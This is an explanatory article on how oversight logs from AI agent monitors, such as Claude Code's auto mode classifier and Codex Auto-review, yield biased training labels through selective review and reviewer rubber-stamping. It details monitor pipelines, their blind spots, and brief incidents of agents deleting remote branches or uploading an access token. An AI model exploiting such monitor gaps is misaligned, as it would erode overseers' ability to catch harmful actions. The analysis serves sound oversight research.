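# Selective labels and rubber-stamping when human oversight logs train AI monitors

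## How an oversight log becomes training data

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Some actions can do damage, so companies that deploy agents often use a second model, called a monitor, to check each action before the agent takes it. The monitor scores the proposed action and then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a human reviewer, who approves or denies it. The oversight log records the actions, the monitor's decisions and the reviewers' decisions.

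An oversight log pairs each action a human reviewed with the reviewer's verdict, so a developer who wants a better monitor could train one to predict those verdicts. But reviewers see only the actions that the current monitor selects, so most actions have no human label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Reviewers also sometimes rubber-stamp actions, approving them without examining them enough to judge them. If a rubber-stamped action is harmful, it enters the training data labeled "safe".

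### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one real system with all of these parts. It originally asked users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the constant clicking led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a model makes most of these decisions instead of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) dates its launch to 24 March 2026. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in auto mode from August, and now lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

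Each action goes through checks in a fixed order, starting with written rules. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow permission the user has set, such as running one particular test suite. Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every command beginning with "python", because they would let the most dangerous commands run unchecked. Edits to ordinary files inside the project folder also run at once, on the reasoning that the user can inspect them later through version control.

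Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier. The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and the current default is Claude Sonnet 5. At launch, Anthropic described a two-stage design. In the first stage, the classifier answers only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the classifier reads the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. The second stage is meant to remove false alarms, and in Anthropic's tests it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

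When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Auto mode pauses only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user was present, the launch version of Claude Code ended the run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic, under the current rules the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working.

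A user can also write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt for chosen commands, such as pushing code to a shared repository. Anthropic also keeps a list of recently denied actions, and the user can mark one for retry. Human decisions therefore enter the log in only a few ways, none of which yields a random sample of what the agent did. When a user leaves a blocked action on the list, the log doesn't show whether they agreed with the block or never looked at it.

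The classifier and the user also judge from different evidence. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the results its tools return, to keep a persuasive agent, or instructions an attacker planted in a web page, from swaying the verdict. A user at a prompt can see much of the removed text on screen, so a later monitor trained on users' verdicts would have to predict them without some of what the users knew.

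OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable monitor called Auto-review, a separate agent that reviews actions that would go outside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where most actions can run freely. This monitor does see tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people decided 3 of the 10,000 actions.

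Human labels are scarce in company-wide monitoring too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activations, continues with model-based reviewers and investigators, and ends with a human response. SecurityBrief reported that an internal OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams, and many were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

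### The four fates of an action

Whatever the product, an action that reaches a monitor of this kind ends in one of four ways.

| Fate of the action | Does it run? | Human label in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the monitor | Yes | None |
| Escalated and approved | Yes | Safe |
| Escalated and denied | No | Unsafe |
| Blocked by the monitor | No | None |

Actions that the monitor allowed or blocked on its own are unreviewed. In auto mode, the allowed ones include every action that the written rules let through before it reached the classifier.

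The harm from an action that ran may become apparent later. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. When an action is blocked or denied, there are no consequences to inspect, so a developer must have someone examine the proposed action and judge whether stopping it prevented any harm.

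The table has no column for whether the action was in fact harmful, because the log has none either. Write *H* for true harmfulness, meaning that the action ought to have been stopped, and *D* for the reviewer's denial. The log contains *D*, for escalated actions only. It does not contain *H*. Two rates connect them:

- The catch rate is P(*D* | harmful, escalated), the share of harmful actions shown to reviewers that they deny.
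- The false denial rate is P(*D* | harmless, escalated), the share of harmless actions shown to reviewers that they deny.

The labels in the log match the truth only when the catch rate is 100% and the false denial rate is zero, and even then only for escalated cases.

Inattention is one reason for a gap between *D* and *H*. Trębacz and colleagues add lack of expertise. Some users approve commands whose consequences they do not understand, and closer reading might not help them. In a product like Claude Code, the reviewer is also the person whose wishes the agent is supposed to follow, so their approval helps to settle whether an action is authorised. Under Anthropic's published rules, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, a command that overwrites a shared code history, but "force-push this branch" does. An approved force push can still destroy a colleague's work, so approval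 does not show that an action is harmless. A user may also deny a harmless command because they would rather do the job differently.

### An example with 100,000 actions

This example uses made-up figures to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor escalates 2,000 actions to reviewers, including 60 of the harmful ones, and allows the other 98,000. It blocks nothing on its own. Reviewers have a catch rate of 15% and a false denial rate of 2%. The catch rate is low but plausible, since paid testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands.

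The reviewers deny 15% of the 60 harmful actions they see, or 9, and approve the other 51. They deny 2% of the 1,940 harmless actions, or about 39, and approve the other 1,901.

| | Escalated, denied | Escalated, approved | Allowed, no label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 51 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 39 | 1,901 | 97,960 | 99,900 |
| All | 48 | 1,952 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The developer sees only the bottom row. To create training data, the developer uses the reviewers' decisions as labels for the 2,000 reviewed actions, which gives 48 "unsafe" labels and 1,952 "safe" ones. About four in five of the "unsafe" labels are on harmless actions. Only 2.6% of the "safe" labels are wrong, but those errors cover 51 of the 60 harmful actions in the reviewed set.

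The developer must either leave the 98,000 unreviewed actions out of the training data or label them safe because the old monitor didn't flag them. If they are left out, the new monitor trains only on actions that the old one flagged. If they are labeled safe, 40 more harmful actions get that label, bringing the total to 91 of the 100 harmful actions.

A human approval in this log is also a worse sign of safety than no label. Approved actions are about 64 times as likely to be harmful as unreviewed ones (2.6% versus 0.04%), because the monitor sent the suspicious actions to the reviewers, who stopped few of them.

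Very little of this shows in the totals. The reviewers issue 48 denials, which looks plausible given 60 harmful actions, but only 9 of those denials are correct. Their approval rate is 97.6%, while perfect reviewers, who denied all 60 harmful actions and nothing else, would have a rate of 97.0%. Anthropic reports that in actual use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The rate alone cannot establish that, though it may well be true. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence because the right answers were known.

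The example assumes more human review than there was in the Codex snapshot. Its reviewers see 2,000 of 100,000 actions, but at the snapshot's rate people would decide 30.

### Who trains on reviewer decisions

There is little published evidence that anyone trains a monitor this way. The closest research system is a permission assistant that Wu, Yang and colleagues built in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. It predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number with a travel-booking tool. The researchers recruited 205 people online, who each answered 20 questions about imagined requests by choosing one of four answers, from "always share" to "never share". They trained and tested the assistant on only the "always" and "never" answers, from participants who had given enough of them. This left 7,563 decisions by 181 people,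 and 5,244 of those decisions allowed sharing.

The assistant gives a language model the user's earlier decisions as examples in its prompt, along with the user's age group, education and attitudes to privacy. It also adds predictions based on people with similar histories when those predictions are confident enough. The language model picks up the pattern from the examples without being retrained. Wu and colleagues divided the questions into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from the other four.

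The assistant matched the user's decision 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest. Agreement fell to 66.9% without any of the user's past decisions and was 77.7% with a history of one to four queries. About 69% of the decisions in the data were to allow, so the assistant beat a rule that always answered "allow" only when it had the user's past decisions.

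These percentages measure agreement with users, not whether the users decided well. The study has some evidence on that too, because the researchers had fixed beforehand which data each tool needed. Nine in ten participants shared unneeded data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and none made the appropriate choice every time. When participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. An assistant that predicted their choices perfectly would also share too much. The participants answered questions about data-sharing scenarios, so the accuracy figures may not apply to shell commands in a live agent.

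Developers can also use past oversight to decide how much review an agent still needs, without training anything. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), advises developers to use "demonstrated agent performance data" to determine when approval requirements can be relaxed. It does not define which data count. If approvals count as successes, the agent in the example above has a 97.6% success rate and a good case for less supervision, even though 51 of its approved actions were harmful. The same chapter names approval fatigue as a weakness of human oversight and proposes graduated autonomy in response, but it gives no method for keeping approvals by fatigued reviewers out of the performance record.

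In their documentation of auto mode and Auto-review, the two companies do not say that users' approvals and denials train the model that checks actions. Anthropic's classifier is a general-purpose model working from a written template, and users correct it by adding rules in ordinary prose. Human decisions still influence it. Anthropic tuned the classifier's first stage against a test set of 52 real actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. There is also a setup command that reads the user's standing permissions and the commands the agent ran in recent sessions, then drafts new entries for the classifier's instructions, which the user accepts or discards as a whole. Permissions that a user once granted can therefore shape the monitor without any change to the model's weights.

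Anthropic's *Data usage* policy says the company trains new models on Claude Code sessions from consumer accounts if the user has turned that setting on, and excludes commercial customers' data unless they choose to provide it. The policy does not mention training the classifier on approvals or denials. The closest statement is in *Is my data used for model training?*, which allows Anthropic to use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. The stated purpose is to enforce the usage policy, which concerns misuse by people more than mistakes by agents. To measure how much harm manually approved sessions contained, Anthropic had a model regrade flagged sessions for severity instead of relying on the users' approvals.

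At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review's usability on requests that users had approved in March 2026. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them overall. The test counted every user approval as correct, so if a user had approved a harmful command, blocking it would have lowered Auto-review's score. The researchers tested the detection of dangerous actions separately, mostly on synthetic cases, because ordinary internal traffic contains too few real ones.

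## Which actions never get a label

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have come back to court. Anyone who trains a model to predict missed court dates therefore has outcomes only for the people judges chose to release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem using this example. Oversight logs have a similar gap, though it arises differently and is easier to fill.

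### Bail and lending

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of defendants before trial, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The other 26.4% have no outcome because they were not released. Under New York law, judges at these hearings are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return, so the decision depends on a single prediction.

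The researchers trained an algorithm to make that prediction from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The researchers could measure that rate directly because the court observed what released defendants did. When the algorithm would jail someone whom a judge released, they therefore know whether jail would have prevented a missed court date. The outcome is missing only when the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed.

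Differences between judges supply some of the missing labels. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges at the same courthouse receive similar defendants. This is called quasi-random assignment. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the court observes what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. If they had jailed the riskiest defendants first, an increase of 6.3 points would have achieved the same reduction. Lakkaraju and colleagues also used differences between judges in contraction, their method for comparing a model with human decision-makers.

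The study's best-known results come from a policy simulation in which judges release defendants in order of predicted risk. In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) calculated that crime, which in the New York data means missed court dates, would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

To get these figures, the researchers needed outcomes for jailed defendants whom the algorithm would release. They estimated these outcomes from released defendants with similar records. That works only if judges had no useful information beyond the record, but judges also see how a defendant behaves at the hearing, among other things. The researchers found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about this hidden information. A model that imitated the judges also outperformed the judges themselves,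 which suggests that the extra information mostly misled them. The gains are still simulated, since no court released those defendants.

Recording every jailed defendant as someone who would have missed court would probably mislabel some of them. Even among the released defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, more than four in ten returned to court. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan also estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk.

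Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) point out in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that lending has the same structure. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan, so a model trained on past loans has no outcomes for applicants the lender turned down, yet it must score new applicants who resemble them. Rejected applicants may differ from borrowers in recorded ways, such as income, and unrecorded ones, such as the impression they made on a loan officer in conversation. Lenders often estimate the missing repayment outcomes, a practice called reject inference. They can also obtain some of the missing labels by granting a few loans they would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

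### When the labeled cases are enough

Let *X* be the information a model receives about a case and *Y* the answer it should predict. Let *S* = 1 if the data contain *Y* for that case, and *S* = 0 otherwise. In the bail study, *X* is the defendant's record, *Y* is whether the defendant misses court, and *S* = 1 for everyone a judge released.

A model trained on the labeled cases estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1), the probability of *Y* among labeled cases with features *X*, but it needs P(*Y* | *X*) to score every case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes these as answers to different questions. A developer who wants to know how likely a defendant with a given record is to miss court gets an estimate only for defendants with that record whom a judge also considered safe to release.

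The two probabilities are related as follows:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1) × P(*S* = 1 | *X*) + P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 0) × P(*S* = 0 | *X*)

The data contain every term on the right except P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 0), the probability among unlabeled cases. Without further assumptions, that term could be anything from 0 to 1. Balachandar and colleagues worked with health records of 54,746 women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram within ten years. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of the women who had one. From those figures alone, the share of all the women with cancer could be as low as 1.5%, if no untested woman had it, or as high as 50.5%, if every untested woman did. The researchers narrowed the range with published incidence statistics, which put the overall share at 2% and so imply a rate of about 1% among the untested. A developer has no comparable statistic for harmful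 actions by AI agents.

Labeled cases are enough by themselves when two conditions hold. One is that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that labeled and unlabeled cases with the same *X* have the same chance of each answer. The term is misleading, because selection can depend heavily on *X*. Judges can release nearly everyone with a clean record and hardly anyone with a long one, and the condition still holds as long as nothing outside the record affects both the judge's choice and the outcome. If something does, labels are *missing not at random*.

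Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Some seem composed at the hearing and others seem agitated. Judges notice the difference, but the records do not include it.

| Manner at the hearing | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 600 | 60 (10%) | 540 | 54 |
| Agitated | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 640 | 94 (14.7%) |

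A model trained on the released defendants would estimate the risk for this record at 14.7%. The true risk is 22%, and among the 360 people in jail it is 35%. The estimate is too low because the judges did their job well and jailed the riskier defendants, which kept them out of the data. A larger sample of released defendants would produce the same wrong estimate with more confidence.

The other condition is *positivity*, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of a label. Formally, P(*S* = 1 | *X* = *x*) must be above zero for every *x* that the model will score. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this often fails under selective labels, even if the record contains everything relevant. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release these defendants, the data contain no outcomes for them. A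 model will still produce a risk score for a murder suspect, but it has to extrapolate from people arrested for other things.

A fixed escalation threshold violates positivity because most of an agent's actions score below it and have no chance of being labeled. Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 actions from 0 to 100, escalates those that score 70 or more, and allows the rest. Suppose also that reviewers never make mistakes, which isolates the effect of the threshold.

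| Monitor's score | Actions | Human labels | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 200 | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| 80–89 | 300 | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| 70–79 | 500 | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| 0–69 | 99,000 | 0 | Unknown |

The harmful share falls by ten points from one band to the next, so a model that continues the trend will predict almost no harm below 70. That may be right, but the old monitor might instead give low scores to one type of data theft, so that 500 of the 99,000 allowed actions are harmful. The human labels would be identical in both cases. Ten times as much data would produce 10,000 labels above the threshold and still none below it. If the monitor also escalated a random 1% of the low-scoring actions, reviewers would label 990 of them, including about five of the 500 harmful ones. Five is a small number, but every kind of action would then have some chance of a label.

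When both conditions hold, P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1) equals P(*Y* | *X*), and a flexible model with enough labels can learn the right probabilities from an unrepresentative sample. When positivity fails, ordinary testing may not reveal it. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 83,311 calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. For the calls they investigate, the records show whether the child was living away from home within two years. The researchers trained a model on those outcomes and used it to score calls that workers would almost certainly have dismissed. In the real data, these risk scores were fairly low, which agrees with the workers' judgment.

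The researchers then made a partly artificial version of the data in which workers correctly dismissed all but the calls they were most likely to investigate. A model trained only on the investigated calls generalized poorly to the dismissed ones. The researchers could see this only after they added confidently dismissed calls to the test set and counted the workers' decisions as correct. Counting those decisions as correct is reasonable if experienced people agree because they know the answer. It is harder to justify for actions that a monitor allowed, where the decisions are consistent because a program applies the same threshold every time.

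### How the monitor and the reviewer hide labels

The monitor's and the reviewer's decisions determine which labels an oversight log contains. When the monitor allows or blocks an action by itself, the log has no human verdict on that action. When the monitor blocks an action or the reviewer denies it, the log has no outcome, because the agent never takes the action that might have caused damage.

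The developer therefore has to say which label *Y* stands for. If *Y* is the reviewer's verdict, *S* = 1 for escalated actions. If *Y* is the damage that followed, *S* = 1 only for actions that ran and whose outcome someone noticed and recorded.

For verdicts, the main problem is usually a failure of positivity, meaning that some actions had no chance of review. A monitor is a program, so a developer can record everything it received. If the old monitor used only that information to decide what to escalate, and the new monitor receives the same information, then any two actions with the same *X* had the same chance of review. Verdicts are then missing at random by construction. This is an advantage over bail, where no one can record everything a judge noticed. A fixed threshold removes much of that advantage because it leaves whole regions of *X* without verdicts.

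The advantage also disappears if something outside the new monitor's input affects who reviews what. In auto mode, a user can mark a recently denied action for retry, perhaps because they know why it was safe. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with probes that read a model's activations, and a later monitor trained only on transcripts would not receive that signal.

A good reviewer blocks dangerous actions and so keeps their outcomes out of the data, as the judge does in the example of the composed and agitated defendants. Suppose a reviewer knows which databases are disposable test copies, but the log records only the deletion commands. The reviewer approves deletions of test copies and denies deletions of live databases. Almost none of the deletions that run cause damage, so a model trained on those outcomes will learn that deleting databases is safe.

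Payment fraud detection is a closer parallel than bail in one respect, because a model usually makes the first decision there too. Investigators have time to check only a small share of the alerts, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022). When a transaction raises no alert, the bank depends on the customer to report fraud, often days later, and some customers rarely read their statements. An agent's allowed action can likewise cause damage that comes to light only if a user notices it, so the lack of a complaint is weak evidence that the action was harmless.

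Blocked transactions are harder to label because no one finds out whether they were fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a common practice of using them as examples of fraud when training later models. A monitor's developer who copied this practice would turn each false alarm into a training example of harm. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a more careful approach, which treats a blocked transaction as only suspected fraud and leaves it unlabeled. It also describes a common remedy of approving a fixed percentage of all transactions regardless of the model's score. This gives an unbiased sample but lets some fraud through. The same remedy would be dangerous for agents, since deleting a production database may do much more damage than a fraudulent purchase.

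Selection also affects test data. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 denied or flagged actions, and it let through 17%, or about nine. Anthropic explains that the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the 17% is a miss rate only for danger that people recognized. The rate for subtler harm could be quite different.

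### Labels added later, and labels that are opinions

Nobody can later find out whether a jailed defendant would have kept the court date, but people can still label an unreviewed action if the developer has kept the transcript. A reviewer can read it and say whether the action should have gone ahead, even if the action was blocked and never ran. The developer can therefore restore positivity after the fact with an audit sample, drawing unreviewed actions with known probabilities and having people label them.

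Some criminal justice data come close to this. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* checked an algorithm's predictions on people who were denied parole and left prison later, when their sentences ended. By then they were older and had served more time, so they may have behaved differently than they would have on parole. A late verdict on an agent's action avoids this problem because it concerns the same action that the monitor scored.

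Anthropic added labels after the fact by having a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 for severity and rate how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, so the percentages can't be used to calculate how often unflagged sessions contain serious harm. The comparison between the two kinds of session could also be off if the pipeline flags them differently.

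The accuracy of a label added later depends on what the stored record contains. In an example from Anthropic, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a computing cluster and tries to delete the job with the closest name. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the search results. If the agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it or made it up. A person who later reads only the classifier's input can't tell either.

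An action's context can matter as much as the command. Uploading code to a company's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one may be a leak. A command that discards uncommitted changes is harmless if there are none. Anthropic has since given the classifier the repository's visibility and its current state before such commands. A developer who wants to label actions later should save that information when each action happens, because the repository may change.

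Reviewers' verdicts also differ from bail and lending records because they are opinions. A court records whether a defendant appeared, and a bank records whether a borrower paid, but a reviewer records what they thought of a proposed action. Two attentive reviewers can therefore disagree about the same command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calls the riskiness of an action "a subjective judgment that depends on context and risk tolerance".

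The difference between a human label and the truth matters little in some work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies data labeling in which a model proposes each label and a person can check it. As in an oversight log, the human label appears only when someone asks for it. One task is to say whether a news article leans left, center or right, and the model's answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the reference human label. Human opinion is a sensible standard for political leaning, but a poorer one for whether a command will destroy a colleague's work, because the reviewer can be factually wrong about that.

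Reviewing every action would eliminate selective labels but not reviewers' errors. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, reviewers had a catch rate of 15% and a false denial rate of 2%. If they reviewed every action at those rates, the log would label 85 of the 100 harmful actions safe and 1,998 harmless actions unsafe. In the notation of the previous section, a model could learn P(*D* | *X*), the probability that a reviewer denies an action, but the developer wants P(*H* | *X*), the probability that the action is harmful.

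| Setting | Label | When the label exists | Can someone add it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Whether the defendant misses court | The judge releases the defendant | No |
| Lending | Whether the borrower repays | The lender grants the loan | No |
| Oversight: verdict | The reviewer's opinion of the action | The monitor escalates the action | Yes, from a sufficiently full transcript |
| Oversight: outcome | The damage the action caused | The action runs and someone notices the result | Only if the action ran |

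### Information missing from the model's input

Even accurate labels can teach a model the wrong lesson if its input omits the reason a case was selected. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes a severe example in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack. The models use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with cardiac catheterization, threading a tube into the heart's arteries. Because the procedure is invasive, they reserve it for patients they are worried about.

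The data came from a hospital emergency department, where 2,437 visits led to catheterization and 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the researchers checked the same models against major cardiac events in the next 30 days, and the AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. This was worse than chance, with higher-risk scores tending to go to patients who had fewer events.

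Some forms of the disease leave little or no trace on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually goes home, and doctors catheterize that patient only if they have another reason for concern, such as worrying symptoms or a blood test. A model that receives only the ECGs of catheterized patients can therefore learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning, even though most patients with normal ECGs who were not catheterized gave doctors no such reason for concern.

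Schubert and colleagues derive this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a fraction π of patients have disease that is invisible on the ECG, whatever their ECG looks like. For a given ECG *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the chance that doctors test a patient who has the invisible disease, and *b*(*x*) the chance that they test one who does not. The odds of invisible disease are then:

- among tested patients, π / (1 − π) × *a*(*x*) / *b*(*x*)
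- among untested patients, π / (1 − π) × (1 − *a*(*x*)) / (1 − *b*(*x*))

In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 patients with normal ECGs have the invisible disease. Doctors test 300 of those 500 (60%) because of their symptoms, and 190 of the other 9,500 (2%). The disease is then present in 61% of tested patients and 2% of untested patients. Another 10,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 500 of them also have the invisible disease. Doctors test 95% of those 500 and 80% of the rest, so only 6% of the tested patients have it. Even if another 30% have disease that does show on the ECG, their total risk is about 36%, well below the 61% for tested patients with normal ECGs. A model that perfectly learned the risks among tested patients would therefore rank normal ECGs as more dangerous than abnormal ones.

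The researchers reproduced the reversal in a simulation where 70% of disease could not be detected from the model's inputs. When doctors tested patients at random, the model's ranking was better than chance. As testing depended more on signs missing from those inputs, performance improved slightly and then fell to an AUC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. The researchers calculated the ideal risk scores from known probabilities, so too little data or poor training cannot explain the result. Reweighting the tested patients according to their ECGs did not prevent the reversal, but reweighting them by their true chance of being tested, which depended on the missing signs, did.

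Some of the drop in the hospital result may come from a change of outcome, because the researchers compared the models with one outcome in tested patients and with cardiac events, an imperfect substitute for missed disease, in untested patients. A second experiment addresses this by comparing models on the same cardiac events in the same untested emergency patients. The researchers trained each model on a different form of the disease, using patients in Chongqing who had all undergone the invasive test. The choice of label changed the results greatly. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack, which leave clearer ECG signs, ranked patients usefully, scoring between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310 and ranked patients in reverse. In the tenth of patients with its lowest scores, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with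 5.7% in the tenth with its highest scores.

An oversight log could produce the same reversal. Suppose a monitor sends human reviewers commands that look dangerous. It also sends them ordinary-looking commands when a separate detector finds planted instructions in a web page the agent has read. Reviewers see the detector's warning and correctly deny most of these ordinary-looking commands. If the next monitor is trained on the commands without the warnings, most of the ordinary-looking commands in its training data will be labeled "unsafe" with no visible reason. It may learn to rate ordinary commands as riskier than openly destructive ones, many of which reviewers approved because the user had asked for them. This prediction is based on the mechanism in the heart study, and the size of the effect in agent logs is unknown.

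Schubert and colleagues recommend either giving the model the missing information or choosing a target it can determine from its input. For a monitor, the developer could record why each action reached a reviewer and include the detector's warning in the training input. If the monitor can receive only commands, the developer could train it to recognize harms visible in the command, such as overwriting a shared code history. A monitor that never receives information about who owns the files cannot learn whether a deletion destroys someone else's work, however many labels it is trained on.

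## How often reviewers approve what they should stop

Reviewers would approve some harmful actions even if the monitor escalated all of them. Psychologists studied similar mistakes in simulated cockpits, radar watches and baggage searches long before AI agents existed. Their experiments separate several causes that the term "approval fatigue" groups together.

### Why people approve the wrong thing

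*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output or silence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that announced events needing a response and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an error of omission. The aid also gave a few instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students made errors of commission by following them about 65% of the time.

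A person supervising an agent can make both errors. Approving a bad command resembles an error of commission, because the agent's proposed command is a kind of recommendation. Assuming a command is safe because the monitor gave no warning resembles an error of omission.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker judged ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained an error. Workers judged about two in three correctly. They caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

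The researchers also required a randomly chosen group of workers to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so its accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for workers who only had to click to reject. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. A reviewer who must justify every denial might likewise deny fewer actions, both harmful and harmless. Because harmful actions are rare, the reviewer's overall accuracy could then rise even if they caught a smaller share of the harmful ones.

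*Complacency* is a failure to check a system that usually works, and it appears mainly when people are busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, discusses a 1993 experiment in which people in a flight simulator had to steer, manage fuel and watch an automated engine monitor. They noticed 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied over the session. People who had only the monitor to watch noticed nearly all of its failures. A developer who answers permission prompts while working on a coding problem is more like the people with three tasks.

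*Vigilance* declines over time even when people have only one task. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% to 15% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. In this task, a tired observer misses a signal by doing nothing. Permission prompts differ because each one requires a response, and a tired reviewer usually clicks "approve".

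The *prevalence effect* is people's tendency to miss targets more often because the targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

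Each cause should produce mistakes in a different part of an oversight log. Automation bias produces them where the agent or the monitor is wrong, complacency when reviewers are busy, and declining vigilance late in a session. The prevalence effect lowers the catch rate throughout a session, so breaks would not remove it.

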